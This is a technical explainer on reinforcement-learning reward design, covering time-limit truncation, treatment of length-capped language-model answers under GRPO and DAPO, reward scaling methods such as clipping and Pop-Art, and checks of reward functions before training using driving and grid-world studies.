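Suppose a Cart Pole agent never drops the pole, every episode stops at 500 steps, and all upright positions look alike to the agent. If the code treats the time limit as a termination, one update in 500 has a target of 1, and the rest have a target of 1 + γV, where V is the current value estimate. The estimate then settles at about 83 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99, and at about 334 instead of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A designer who raises γ to make the agent look further ahead would therefore lose much of the benefit.

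Reporting a truncation can also be a mistake, because a time limit is sometimes part of the task. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper always reports a truncation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap is treated as a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If it is treated as a truncation, the agent drives more safely but more slowly, as though the race will continue. Gymnasium's tutorial advises reporting a termination when the limit is part of the task.

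### Language-model answers that reach the limit

Designers also limit the length of a language model's answers during training, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). They often limit the number of turns for agents that use tools. If the model reaches a limit before giving a final answer, the checker has nothing to mark as correct.

Partial-episode bootstrapping is often unavailable when a language model's answer is cut off at a length limit. Many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage from how far its reward is above or below the group's average. GRPO has no value function, so it can't estimate the reward the model would have received after the cutoff. The designer can instead count the answer as a failure, leave it out of the update, penalise length gradually, or reward whatever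 the model completed.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, initially gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an answer cut off at the length limit. The paper argues that this adds noise because it penalizes sound reasoning just for being too long. The researchers first tried masking, which removes cut-off answers from the update so that they make no token more or less likely.

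They also designed a graded penalty, which doesn't apply to answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty grows steadily from 0 to 1, and generation stops at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The longest correct answer receives 0, which is still more than any wrong answer receives. A wrong answer receives −1 if it is short and −2 if it reaches the limit, so a model that is going to fail gets a higher reward by stopping early.

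The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Masking raised the score from 30 to 36 percent. Another change raised it to 38, and the graded penalty then raised it to 41. Each change was added to the previous ones, so the gains might have been different in another order.

Later results are mixed. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both remedies on CountDown, a number puzzle, with a 3-billion-parameter model and found neither effective. Masking led to the longest answers, probably because an answer that ran over the limit was no longer penalized. The graded penalty led to the shortest answers, and this restricted exploration.

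Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At the start of the first stage, the limit cut off roughly 30 percent of answers, and masking them helped noticeably. The benefit was smaller in the second stage and almost disappeared by the third. In the last stage, the model did better when cut-off answers received a negative reward. The table gives accuracy in percent after that stage on two maths and two coding benchmarks.

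| Benchmark | Cut-off answers masked | Cut-off answers penalised |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The difference on AIME 2024 is not much larger than the random variation between repeated tests, but all four differences point the same way.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern with another family of models. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. The paper's explanation is that many of the answers cut off at 8,000 tokens contained reasoning that needed more room, while those cut off at 20,000 were more often repetitive text that would never have ended. Masking therefore had less good reasoning to protect at the higher limit.

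Cut-off answers can also become less common during training without any special treatment. In *PAEC* (2026), which used a limit below 8,192 tokens, about a tenth of answers were cut off at first, but this share dropped quickly as the model adapted to the limit.

A compromise is to mask only some of the cut-off answers. For coding models, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) does not mask answers that end in repetition, which it detects by checking whether the last 128 tokens match the 128 before them, and masks a set share of the rest. Masking all cut-off answers made performance rise quickly and then drop. Selective masking was more stable and reached higher final performance than masking all or none.

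Agents that use tools also run into turn limits. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) excludes a run from the update if it failed only because it reached a token or turn limit, but still includes its reward in the group's average. Suppose one run out of four succeeds with a reward of 1 and the other three reach the limit with a reward of 0. The average over all four is 0.25, so the successful run is 0.75 above average and the agent can learn from it. If the average covered only the successful run, that run's reward would equal the average and the agent would learn nothing from it.

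In *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains agents to fix software, giving cut-off runs a reward of zero and masking them caused the reward to decline until training collapsed. The earlier DeepSWE project had reported that the same treatment made training more stable. SWE-Master's method trained stably and led to longer runs, but it changed both the reward design and the masking, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking.

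Masking may also leave nothing to learn from when the limit is very short. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) avoids this by putting several problems in one prompt and rewarding every correct answer that the model completes before the cut. In its example, four attempts at a set of three problems produce 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers, and none finishes the set. The rewards are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and ⅓, with an average of ⅓, so the model can still learn that the third attempt was better than the first. Masking all four would discard this information. The paper recommends tracking how many groups contain answers with different rewards, because neither the average reward nor the share of cut-off answers shows whether the model is getting a useful signal.

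### When a token limit is part of the task

A token limit is a real constraint if the finished system must work within it, for example because users won't wait longer or because the text has to fit in a fixed space. An answer that exceeds the limit is then a failure, and the designer should score it as one. The limit also needs to be the same every time or appear in the prompt. Otherwise the model has information about roughly how much it has written, but not about how much space is left. If longer answers are acceptable but less desirable, a penalty that grows with length represents this better than a sudden cutoff, provided its size reflects how much less desirable they are.

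If the limit only saves memory during training and the finished system will have more room, a cut-off answer reveals little about whether the reasoning was good, so masking is the more natural choice, though not always the better one. In the last stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, penalising cut-off answers worked better than masking them, as one might expect when the limit is the same in training and testing. But the model trained with penalties still scored higher when the researchers doubled the testing limit to about 64,000 tokens, with 73.0 against 72.4 percent on AIME 2024 and 48.7 against 45.7 percent on LiveCodeBench v6. It had learned to write more concisely, which evidently did no harm when it had more room. A designer should therefore read a sample of the cut-off answers before deciding. If most of them are repeating themselves, a penalty discourages behaviour that would be useless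 at any length.

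## Scaling rewards so that the agent can learn from them

In the running example, rewards of 1,000 and 20,000 have the same best policy as rewards of 1 and 20, but a neural network may learn from one pair and fail with the other. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this on a small game called Catch with A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together. A2C scored 0.993 with the ordinary rewards, 0.002 with every reward multiplied by 1,000, and 0.008 with every reward divided by 1,000. The scores exclude the multiplier, so the low ones mean the agent played about as badly as a random one.

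### Gradients and value errors

Training adjusts a value network in proportion to its error, the gap between its estimate and the target. Estimates usually start near zero, so larger rewards cause larger errors and larger adjustments. Very large adjustments can make the network worse, and with very small ones it learns almost nothing.

A smaller learning rate only partly makes up for larger rewards, because the adjustments do not grow equally throughout the network. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that adjustments to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets, but adjustments to earlier layers grow with the square of the targets. The adjustment to an earlier layer depends on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the targets. Once the last layer has adapted, multiplying the rewards by 1,000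 therefore makes the adjustments to earlier layers a million times larger.

Rewards far from zero cause a related problem. In the Atari game Skiing, the agent receives a large negative reward at every step. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) found that a value network whose output starts near zero could take 500 million frames just to learn the average value. Starting the output at the average return removed this delay, and the agent passed human performance within 2 billion frames.

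### Rewards against entropy and KL terms

Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, to keep the agent exploring. For a single decision, the policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q/α)

where Q is the action's value. Suppose there are two actions whose values differ by 1, and α is 1. The agent then chooses the better action 73 percent of the time. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 10, this rises to over 99.9 percent, and if the designer divides them by 10, it falls to 52 percent. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing α by 10. With an entropy bonus, a common factor therefore does change the best policy. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* suggests reducing the rewards if the policy loses its randomness too quickly.

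Some algorithms, such as SAC, count the entropy bonus in the return, so it builds up over the episode. An agent that chooses at random between two actions has an entropy of about 0.69 per step. With an entropy weight of α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted bonus for doing this forever is 69. In the running example, looping earns 24.6, so the agent does better by acting at random than by looping perfectly. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the loop's return to 246 and leaves the bonus at 69.

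Language-model training often uses a KL penalty instead, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, a correct answer earns 1, and β is 1. The best policy then answers correctly 23 percent of the time. With a reward of 10, that rises to more than 99.9 percent.

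When a learned model supplies the rewards, the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. Multiplying the rewards by ten weakens this protection as much as dividing β by ten. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a rule-based answer checker makes this protection unnecessary, and they set β to 0.

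### Clipping

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes DQN, a deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. During training, every positive reward was set to 1 and every negative reward to −1, which made it easier to use the same learning rate for seven games. Across the wider set of 57 Atari games, the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

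The DQN paper acknowledged that an agent trained on clipped rewards cannot tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet and eating a ghost both earn 1 after clipping, although a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points. When no rewards are negative, the agent maximises how often it is rewarded rather than its total score.

Clipping would set both rewards in the running example to 1. At γ = 0.97, the value of finishing would fall from 8.27 to 0.41 while the value of looping stayed at 7.96, so looping would be worth nearly twenty times as much as finishing. Dividing both rewards by 20 would bring them into the same range as clipping does, but keep their ratio.

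Schaul and colleagues point out that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. Clipping still works well on many Atari games, where collecting rewards frequently is usually a good way to score. In their comparison of scaling methods for an agent with one value output, clipping produced the highest mean score.

### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping without losing its benefits for learning. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value targets. The network predicts a normalised value n, and the actual estimate is

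σn + μ

Changing μ and σ alone would change every state's estimate, including estimates that were already correct. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same time to cancel the change. Suppose a state has an estimate of 3, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Larger rewards then raise μ to 5 and σ to 10. Pop-Art changes the state's normalised value from 3 to −0.2, so the estimate remains 10 × (−0.2) + 5 = 3.

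The researchers tested this correction on a network trained to output the value of a binary number. Most targets were below 1,024, but every thousandth was 65,535. Without normalisation, the network needed such a small learning rate that it barely improved between the large targets. With normalisation but no correction to the last layer, it learned faster, but each large target disrupted its outputs for the smaller ones. Pop-Art, which combines normalisation with the correction, avoided both problems.

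The size of the gradients affects how far training moves the network's weights. Across 95 percent of the 57 Atari games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with the original rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art. With Pop-Art, a learning rate that suits one game is therefore much more likely to suit the others.

The effect on scores was mixed. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The mean difference was 34 percentage points on a scale where 100 percent is human performance, but the median difference was only 0.4 points. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, it rushed to shoot the mothership, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The agent trained with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run.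 Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the horizon, which at γ = 0.99 was only about a dozen seconds for both agents.

On Catch, Pop-Art raised A2C's score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were 1,000 times larger, but did not help when they were 1,000 times smaller. Normalising value targets evidently does not solve every problem of scale. A fixed entropy bonus in A2C could easily outweigh tiny rewards, though the experiment does not show that this was the cause.

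### Return-based scaling and other methods

Schaul and colleagues leave the rewards and value targets alone and divide each value error by a scale σ:

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)·E(G²)

Here Var is the variance, E is the average, R is the reward at a step and G is the return from that step. The discount γ varies because it counts as zero on an episode's last step. If an agent in the running example always finishes the hard task at γ = 0.99, σ is about 4.7, so an error of 20 becomes 4.2. Doubling the rewards doubles both the errors and σ, so the scaled errors stay the same.

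Simpler scales address only part of the problem. The standard deviation of the rewards doesn't change if the designer adds 100 to every reward, although the returns change enormously. The standard deviation of the returns doesn't depend on whether they change smoothly or jump from one step to the next. Dividing by the size of the network's recent errors enlarges the remaining noise as the estimates become accurate, because the errors shrink.

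Pop-Art's scale follows recent targets, so an extreme reward can disrupt learning. In Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at a million points, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's scale jumped and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Return-based scaling, which uses all past data, remained stable. However, it made no meaningful difference to the scores of agents with a single value output. Schaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to Adam, a widely used training method that already adapts the size of each update to recent gradients.

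DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, uses a function called symlog, which compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 20 into 3.04. DreamerV3's networks predict these compressed numbers and then reverse the compression, so a reward of 20 still counts as 20. If a designer applied symlog to the rewards themselves, the hard task, with its reward of 20, would be worth only 4.4 times as much as the easy task, with its reward of 1. Reversing the compression can introduce a bias. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 20, the average compressed reward is 1.52, which converts back to 3.6 instead of the true average of 10.

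OpenAI Five learned to play the team game Dota 2, where its rewards grew during each match as the players became more powerful. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes of game time that had passed. This kept late rewards from dominating, but it also meant that the same achievement earned less later in the match.

| Method | What it changes | Can it change the best policy? |
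|---|---|---|
| One constant for all rewards | Rewards | Only with an entropy or KL term |
| Clipping | Rewards | Yes |
| Weights that depend on time | Rewards | Yes |
| Pop-Art | Value targets | Not for a single task without an entropy or KL term |
| Return-based scaling | Value errors | No |
| Symlog predictions | The form of the network's predictions | No, but estimates may be biased |

### Several tasks in one network

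Scale matters more when one network learns several tasks, because a task with large errors can take over the updates. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) trained a single agent to play all 57 Atari games. The size of a game's updates depends on how large its rewards are, how often they arrive and how well the agent already plays. Clipping limits only the size of the rewards, so a game that gives a clipped reward at every step can still have returns a hundred times larger than one that gives a single reward per episode.

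The researchers gave each game its own μ and σ and used them to normalise the value and policy updates. The baseline was IMPALA, a system that collects experience from many copies of the environment at once. The table gives each agent's median score across the 57 games, as a percentage of human performance.

| Rewards | IMPALA | IMPALA with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7 | 110.7 |
| Original | 0.3 | 107.0 |

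With the original rewards, the baseline learned almost nothing on the typical game. Pop-Art also helped on 30 tasks in a three-dimensional environment, where the rewards are less varied, raising the mean score on the test versions from 58.4 to 72.8 percent. The gain is far larger than in the single-game experiments, which suggests that most of the benefit came from balancing the games against each other.

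Schaul and colleagues found the same pattern within a single game. They trained a network with ten value outputs, one for each combination of five discount factors and either clipped or original rewards. Without scaling, errors at different discount factors typically differed about 100-fold, and the agent did no better than one with a single output. With return-based scaling, it did much better, but the experiment had only one run per game.

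Balancing can change what the agent learns if the network is too small to play every game well. Dividing a game's policy updates by σ gives its points less weight when the agent has to play one game worse to play another better. This is appropriate if the designer cares equally about every game, but not if a point is worth the same in every game.

### Group normalisation for language models

GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same question, has its own form of scaling. It calculates each answer's advantage as

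(reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | If correct, without the division | If wrong, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
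| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

A single success has a large advantage because it is rare, while eight identical rewards give no signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the advantages and their balance against a KL penalty stay the same. The division also brings the advantages for questions with different reward ranges to a similar scale, much as Pop-Art does for games.

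### The argument over the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces a bias, because it gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but omits the division.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes the bias to larger advantages in nearly decided groups, but only the rare answers in those groups have larger advantages. The average size of the advantages is 0.66 in a group with one correct answer, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Comparing the two formulas shows the bias, because dropping the division lowers the average from 0.66 to 0.22 in the first group, but only from 1 to 0.5 in the second.

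*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what GRPO maximises as a result. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Without the division, a small increase in p counts equally on every question. With it, and with a very large group, the increase has a weight of

1/√(p(1−p))

GRPO divides each question's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate is p, this multiplies the advantages by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over questions, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, maximises the average of p. Raising one question's success rate from 1 to 5 percent adds 0.25 to GRPO's total, while raising another's from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.20. Dr. GRPO gives the second improvement two and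 a half times as much weight as the first.

The bias is much weaker with small groups. A model that solves a question 1 percent of the time gets at least one correct answer in only 8 percent of groups of eight, and it learns nothing from the other groups. Averaged over all groups, the weight is about 2.6 at p = 0.01 and 1.9 at p = 0.5. At this group size, improving from 50 to 60 percent counts for more than improving from 1 to 5 percent, as it does under Dr. GRPO.

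Giving hard questions extra weight is not necessarily a mistake either. A designer may want the model to learn from a rare success, and a model that solves every question is optimal under both formulas. The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when rewards can take any value. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the last has an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight, even though the difference of 0.01 could easily be noise. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that a small standard deviation can make training unstable.

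The experimental evidence is limited. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method and found that Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers while maintaining reasoning performance. But Dr. GRPO also removes a second bias, which comes from averaging the update over an answer's length. Under GRPO, each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token answer. This directly favours long wrong answers and is probably the main reason for the difference in length.

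*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the formula in stages on a 1-billion-parameter model that solved school maths problems. After 80 training steps, accuracy was 52.6 percent with GRPO, and 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

The division has a different effect when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in the group, as with a diversity bonus. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the division shifted the probabilities that training settled on by up to 0.19. The shift rose and fell irregularly with group size, so a designer who changes the number of attempts may also change what the model learns.

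### Several rewards for one answer

Designers often reward a language model for several things at once, such as a correct answer, the right format and a reasonable length. The usual method adds up these rewards and then applies GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose there are two attempts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one attempt earns nothing, the advantages are −1 and 1 whether the other attempt earns one reward or both.

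The paper's method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. In the example, an attempt has an advantage of 1 if it earns one reward and 2 if it earns both. A final normalisation across the whole batch of questions keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds more rewards.

An example with four attempts shows what this does when two of them have the same total for different reasons. The advantages are given before the final normalisation.

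| Attempt | Format reward | Correctness reward | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

Normalising each reward separately distinguishes the fourth attempt from the first two, but ranks this correct attempt below the two incorrect ones. Format errors are rarer than wrong answers in this group, so the division gives them more weight. GDPO thus keeps the difficulty bias and applies it to each reward. A designer who cares more about correctness has to give the correctness reward a larger weight.

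Normalising each reward separately cannot recover every distinction between attempts. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three attempts with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for one goal and 0, 0 and 1 for the other. Each attempt totals 1, so GRPO gives no signal. GDPO produces non-zero advantages for each reward, but with equal weights these cancel, so the model still learns nothing from the three attempts.

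The researchers first tested GDPO on tool calling, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. The table gives percentages for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

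Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, stopped the model from learning the format. This may be because the correctness reward has a much wider range than the format reward. If four attempts are equally correct and only one has the right format, that attempt's advantage is 1.73 with the division and 0.75 without it. Differences in the correctness reward can be as large as 6, so without the division they can outweigh the format reward. A designer who drops the division should put the rewards on a common scale first.

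Other projects have since adopted GDPO, including *APE* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent.

### When the easy reward takes over

A model can still learn the easiest reward first when rewards are normalised. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained three models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO, which became unstable after about 400 steps.

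The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets, both in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but all three models were less accurate than before training and had mainly learned to be brief. Across all five maths benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO's advantage is therefore less consistent than the paper claims, though its largest gains are much bigger than its losses.

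On the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. With GRPO, this is partly because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can cancel the weight. If every answer in the group is wrong, only the length reward varies, so an answer within the limit has the same advantage whether its length reward is 1 or 0.25.

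A more effective change was to give the length reward only when the answer was correct. A short wrong answer then earns 0, a long correct one earns 1 and a short correct one earns 2. This condition raised the AIME accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above its accuracy before training, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With GRPO, accuracy improved less, from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, and 29.2 percent of answers were over the limit. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of three points is about one problem.

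With the condition in place, changing the length reward's weight had a more predictable effect. PyTorch's guide describes a similar option, multiplying the parts of a reward instead of adding them. Multiplying the correctness reward by the length reward would give nothing for a long correct answer, so this option suits cases where every goal is essential.

The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code, using the conditional length reward and the share of tests passed. The model passed more tests when trained with GDPO than with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that ran without errors, it passed about the same number of tests under both methods, but GDPO led to fewer errors and fewer answers over the length limit on every benchmark.

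## Testing a reward design

A designer can find many bad rewards with a short calculation before any training. The designer writes down the intended behaviour and the plausible ways of avoiding it, then checks which has the highest return.

### Comparing returns before training

The comparison has five steps:

1. Write out the intended behaviour as a sequence of steps, with the reward at each step.
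2. Do the same for the likely degenerate policies, such as repeating the easiest reward, standing still, ending the episode at the first chance and finishing only the easy parts.
3. Rank all of these by preference, before looking at any returns.
4. Compute each return with the discount factor and the episode endings that the training code will use.
5. Compare the two rankings, and repeat the calculation with the fastest possible loop and the slowest plausible route to the goal.

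The table does this for the running example at γ = 0.99, under two rules for ending the episode.

| Behaviour | Return with no time limit | Return if the episode terminates at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Start the hard task at once | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Loop seven times, then do the hard task | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Loop until the end | 24.6 | 11.2 |
| Do the easy subtask once, then stand still | 0.97 | 0.97 |
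| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

The designer wants the first row to have the highest return, but it doesn't under either rule. With termination at step 60, the agent gets the highest return by looping first, which may be acceptable if the hard task isn't urgent. If the designer bootstraps at step 60, the last column doesn't describe the task the agent is trained on.

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favor the wrong policy when the agent's actions can fail. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a successful drive a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. That order is right, but a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The agent would therefore drive, although most people would rather leave such a car parked.

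### The crash risk in a driving reward

The designer can work out how much risk a reward accepts. Let S, I and C be the returns for success, idling and crashing. A policy that crashes with probability q has an expected return of (1−q)S + qC, which equals I when

q = (S − I)/(S − C)

Below this probability, driving has a higher return than staying parked. In Knox's slides it is 10/60, or about 17 percent.

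Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to published rewards, including one that Isele and colleagues (2018) used to train a car to cross intersections. The car receives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes 20 steps, that a crash happens halfway, and that a parked car waits until the episode ends after 100 steps. They leave out discounting, but Isele and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so the table gives results with and without it.

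| | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross safely | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stay parked | −1.00 | −0.63 |
| Crash halfway | −10.10 | −9.23 |
| Crash probability at which driving and parking are equal | 16.5% | 12.9% |

Without discounting, driving is the better policy even if the car crashes in almost one crossing out of six, or about once every 110 metres of driving.

The time limit also affects this threshold. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at intersections where the car's view was blocked, to give it time to be careful. The longer limit raises the total penalty for waiting until time runs out from 1 to 3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds and rewards are not discounted, the acceptable crash probability rises from 16.5 to 35 percent.

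The designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000 to bring the threshold down to one crash in 10,000 crossings. Such a large penalty is hard to learn from, and Knox warns that clipping can cancel its effect. If the training code limits every reward to between −1 and 1, the threshold becomes 95 percent, whatever penalty the designer wrote.

Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. They recommend starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. In both cases the final reward expresses the risk the designer accepts.

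### How the published driving rewards did

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 of them closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the 10 reward functions, they could compare the return from driving halfway and then crashing with the return from staying parked. Crashing halfway has the higher return under seven of the nine.

The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 for every metre of progress, subtracts 2 if the car fully leaves its lane, and subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes at the halfway point gets a return of about 501, compared with 0 for a car that stays parked.

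The other two rewards rank the crash below parking, but by a rough estimate from US accident data, both still allow driving less safe than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. The stricter one would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver. These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven rewards that failed the first test was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. But the gap between 501 and 0 is so large that the assumptions are unlikely to matter much.

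Thirteen of the 19 papers also based rewards on how the car drove rather than on outcomes, for example by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight such papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely stated which rewards defined the task and which were shaping. The review covers research from several years ago and provides little evidence about the driving systems now on the road.

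### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers find a reward by training an agent, watching what it does, adjusting the reward and trying again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way. A reward designed like this can overfit, working well with the algorithm and settings used for tuning but badly with others.

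Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. The outcome measure is how many of 200 steps the agent spends not hungry. The training reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

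They trained agents with Q-learning on 5,196 versions of this reward and with four different algorithms on 107 versions, using ten agents for each version and setting. They then ranked the rewards by the outcome measure summed over training. The table shows how well the rankings agreed when one setting changed. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were in the same order, and 0 means they were unrelated.

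| What changed | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Any other pair of the four algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with this reward at γ = 0.8 were not hungry for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

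The correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat, because random variation between runs pushes them towards zero and a new discount factor can change the best policy as well as the speed of learning. The comparison between algorithms is easier to interpret because all 107 rewards had the intended best policy, at least in the easier layouts. Even in that comparison, a reward's rank with one algorithm was a poor guide to its rank with another.

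### What experts got wrong

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty within an hour. All the available algorithms could learn from the outcome measure itself, but 97 percent of participants added shaping.

The researchers used value iteration to compute the best policy under each participant's final reward function. For 53 percent of participants, this policy failed to do the task properly in at least one layout. Most of these reward functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners. The longer walk made staying by the water better, much as a slower hard task makes looping better in the running example.

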